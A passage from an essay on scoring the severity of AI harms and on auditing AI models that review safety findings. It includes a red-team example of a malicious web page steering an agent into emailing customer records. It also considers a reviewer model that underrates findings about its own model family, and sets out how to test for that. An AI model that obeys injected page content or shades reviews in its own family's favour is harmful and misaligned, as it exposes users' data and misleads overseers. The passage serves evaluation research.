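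The AIVSS formula makes high scores hard to avoid. If the factors add up to 7.5, as in several of the examples, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.3, which is High. But strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, a figure OWASP calls provisional, so no flaw can exceed 6.7, which is Medium. As it stands, a model could apply AIVSS perfectly and still give a team little help in ranking the flaws of a highly autonomous agent.

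OWASP also warns against averaging the scores, because a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. *AI Harmonics* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI harms. People may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses Mylius's tool to rate ten kinds of harm from past incidents on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating that differed from a person's by one or two points. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That comparison favours the tool for the reason given in the audit example, and MIT has not yet published the study behind it.

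Thresholds for the worst harms differ by orders of magnitude. The scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves its top level for more than a million deaths or comparable damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. These documents have different purposes, but a model asked whether an incident is "catastrophic" needs to be told which threshold applies.

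Some harms fit none of these scales well. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents. Mass-produced sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots each reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the criteria included no way to combine ratings across categories.

### What carries over to AI safety review

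A red-team finding is a weakness that testers discover by attacking a system on purpose. For example, a malicious web page in a test environment might trick an agent into emailing a file of fake customer records to an outside address. The testers have shown that the page can control the agent's email tool. They claim that an attacker could steal the company's real customer data, but they don't know whether the deployed agent can open that data or needs a person's approval to send email.

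Splitting the finding this way should help a model here as much as it does with a bug report. The company often has the missing facts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. But *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams often work without a practical threat model. Without one, neither a person nor a model can judge whether a realistic attacker would get the agent to open that page.

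The CVSS rule against counting speculative harm is less suited to AI safety review. Gomez and colleagues describe a security hole in an agent platform that caused harm at level 2 or 3 but could have reached level 4 or 5. They also argue that some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, warrant a response before any harm appears. A reviewer who counted only demonstrated harm would rate both cases too low.

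A team can handle this by rating actual and potential harm separately. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the MIT data as already separating direct, indirect and inferred severity. Ratings of potential harm will probably be less reliable. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people coded 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.58 on whether to flag a plausible worst case, though the two figures use different statistics.

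Calibration is harder still for AI safety findings. A security firm can reproduce a software flaw, but a finding that a model sometimes deceives its users may never lead to a recorded incident, even if the danger is real. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that incident databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and favour dramatic events. An audit can therefore measure whether a model agrees with experts about safety findings, but it can seldom establish whether the experts are right.

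Mengesha and colleagues ran a small audit of this kind, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and several people decided whether incidents matched a precise question. On injuries from self-driving vehicles, the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.69 compared with 0.56. On the narrower question of whether the harmful event had occurred, the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, at 0.51 compared with 0.80. Only three people rated these incidents, so the differences are uncertain, but they show why an audit should report each judgement separately.

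A model's review of code that enforces safety rules is easier to test, because a team can plant faults in the code. For example, a program that records an agent's actions might silently skip any entry over a certain length. The team gives the model this version and a corrected one, without saying who wrote them, and measures recall and the false positive rate.

Risk reports resemble design documents, and a developer's statement that the risk is low gives the model a verdict before it starts its review. A team can remove that statement and ask the model to list each claim, the evidence for it and any unsupported assumptions. To test the model, the team could delete an essential result from some copies of the report and count how often the model detects the omission. A high detection rate would justify using the model to find gaps, but not to approve the system.

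The reviewing model may also be related to the system under review, and models tend to prefer their own output. Suppose people identify 40 serious findings about the reviewer's own model family and 40 about a competitor's. The reviewer underrates 15 of the findings about its own family and 5 of those about the competitor's, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The reviewer could be favouring its own family, or the findings about that family could be harder to judge. The team can test this by giving the same 80 findings to the competitor's model. If that model also underrates about 15 of the findings about the reviewer's family, difficulty is the more likely explanation. If it underrates only 5 of them, the original reviewer shouldn't rank those findings.
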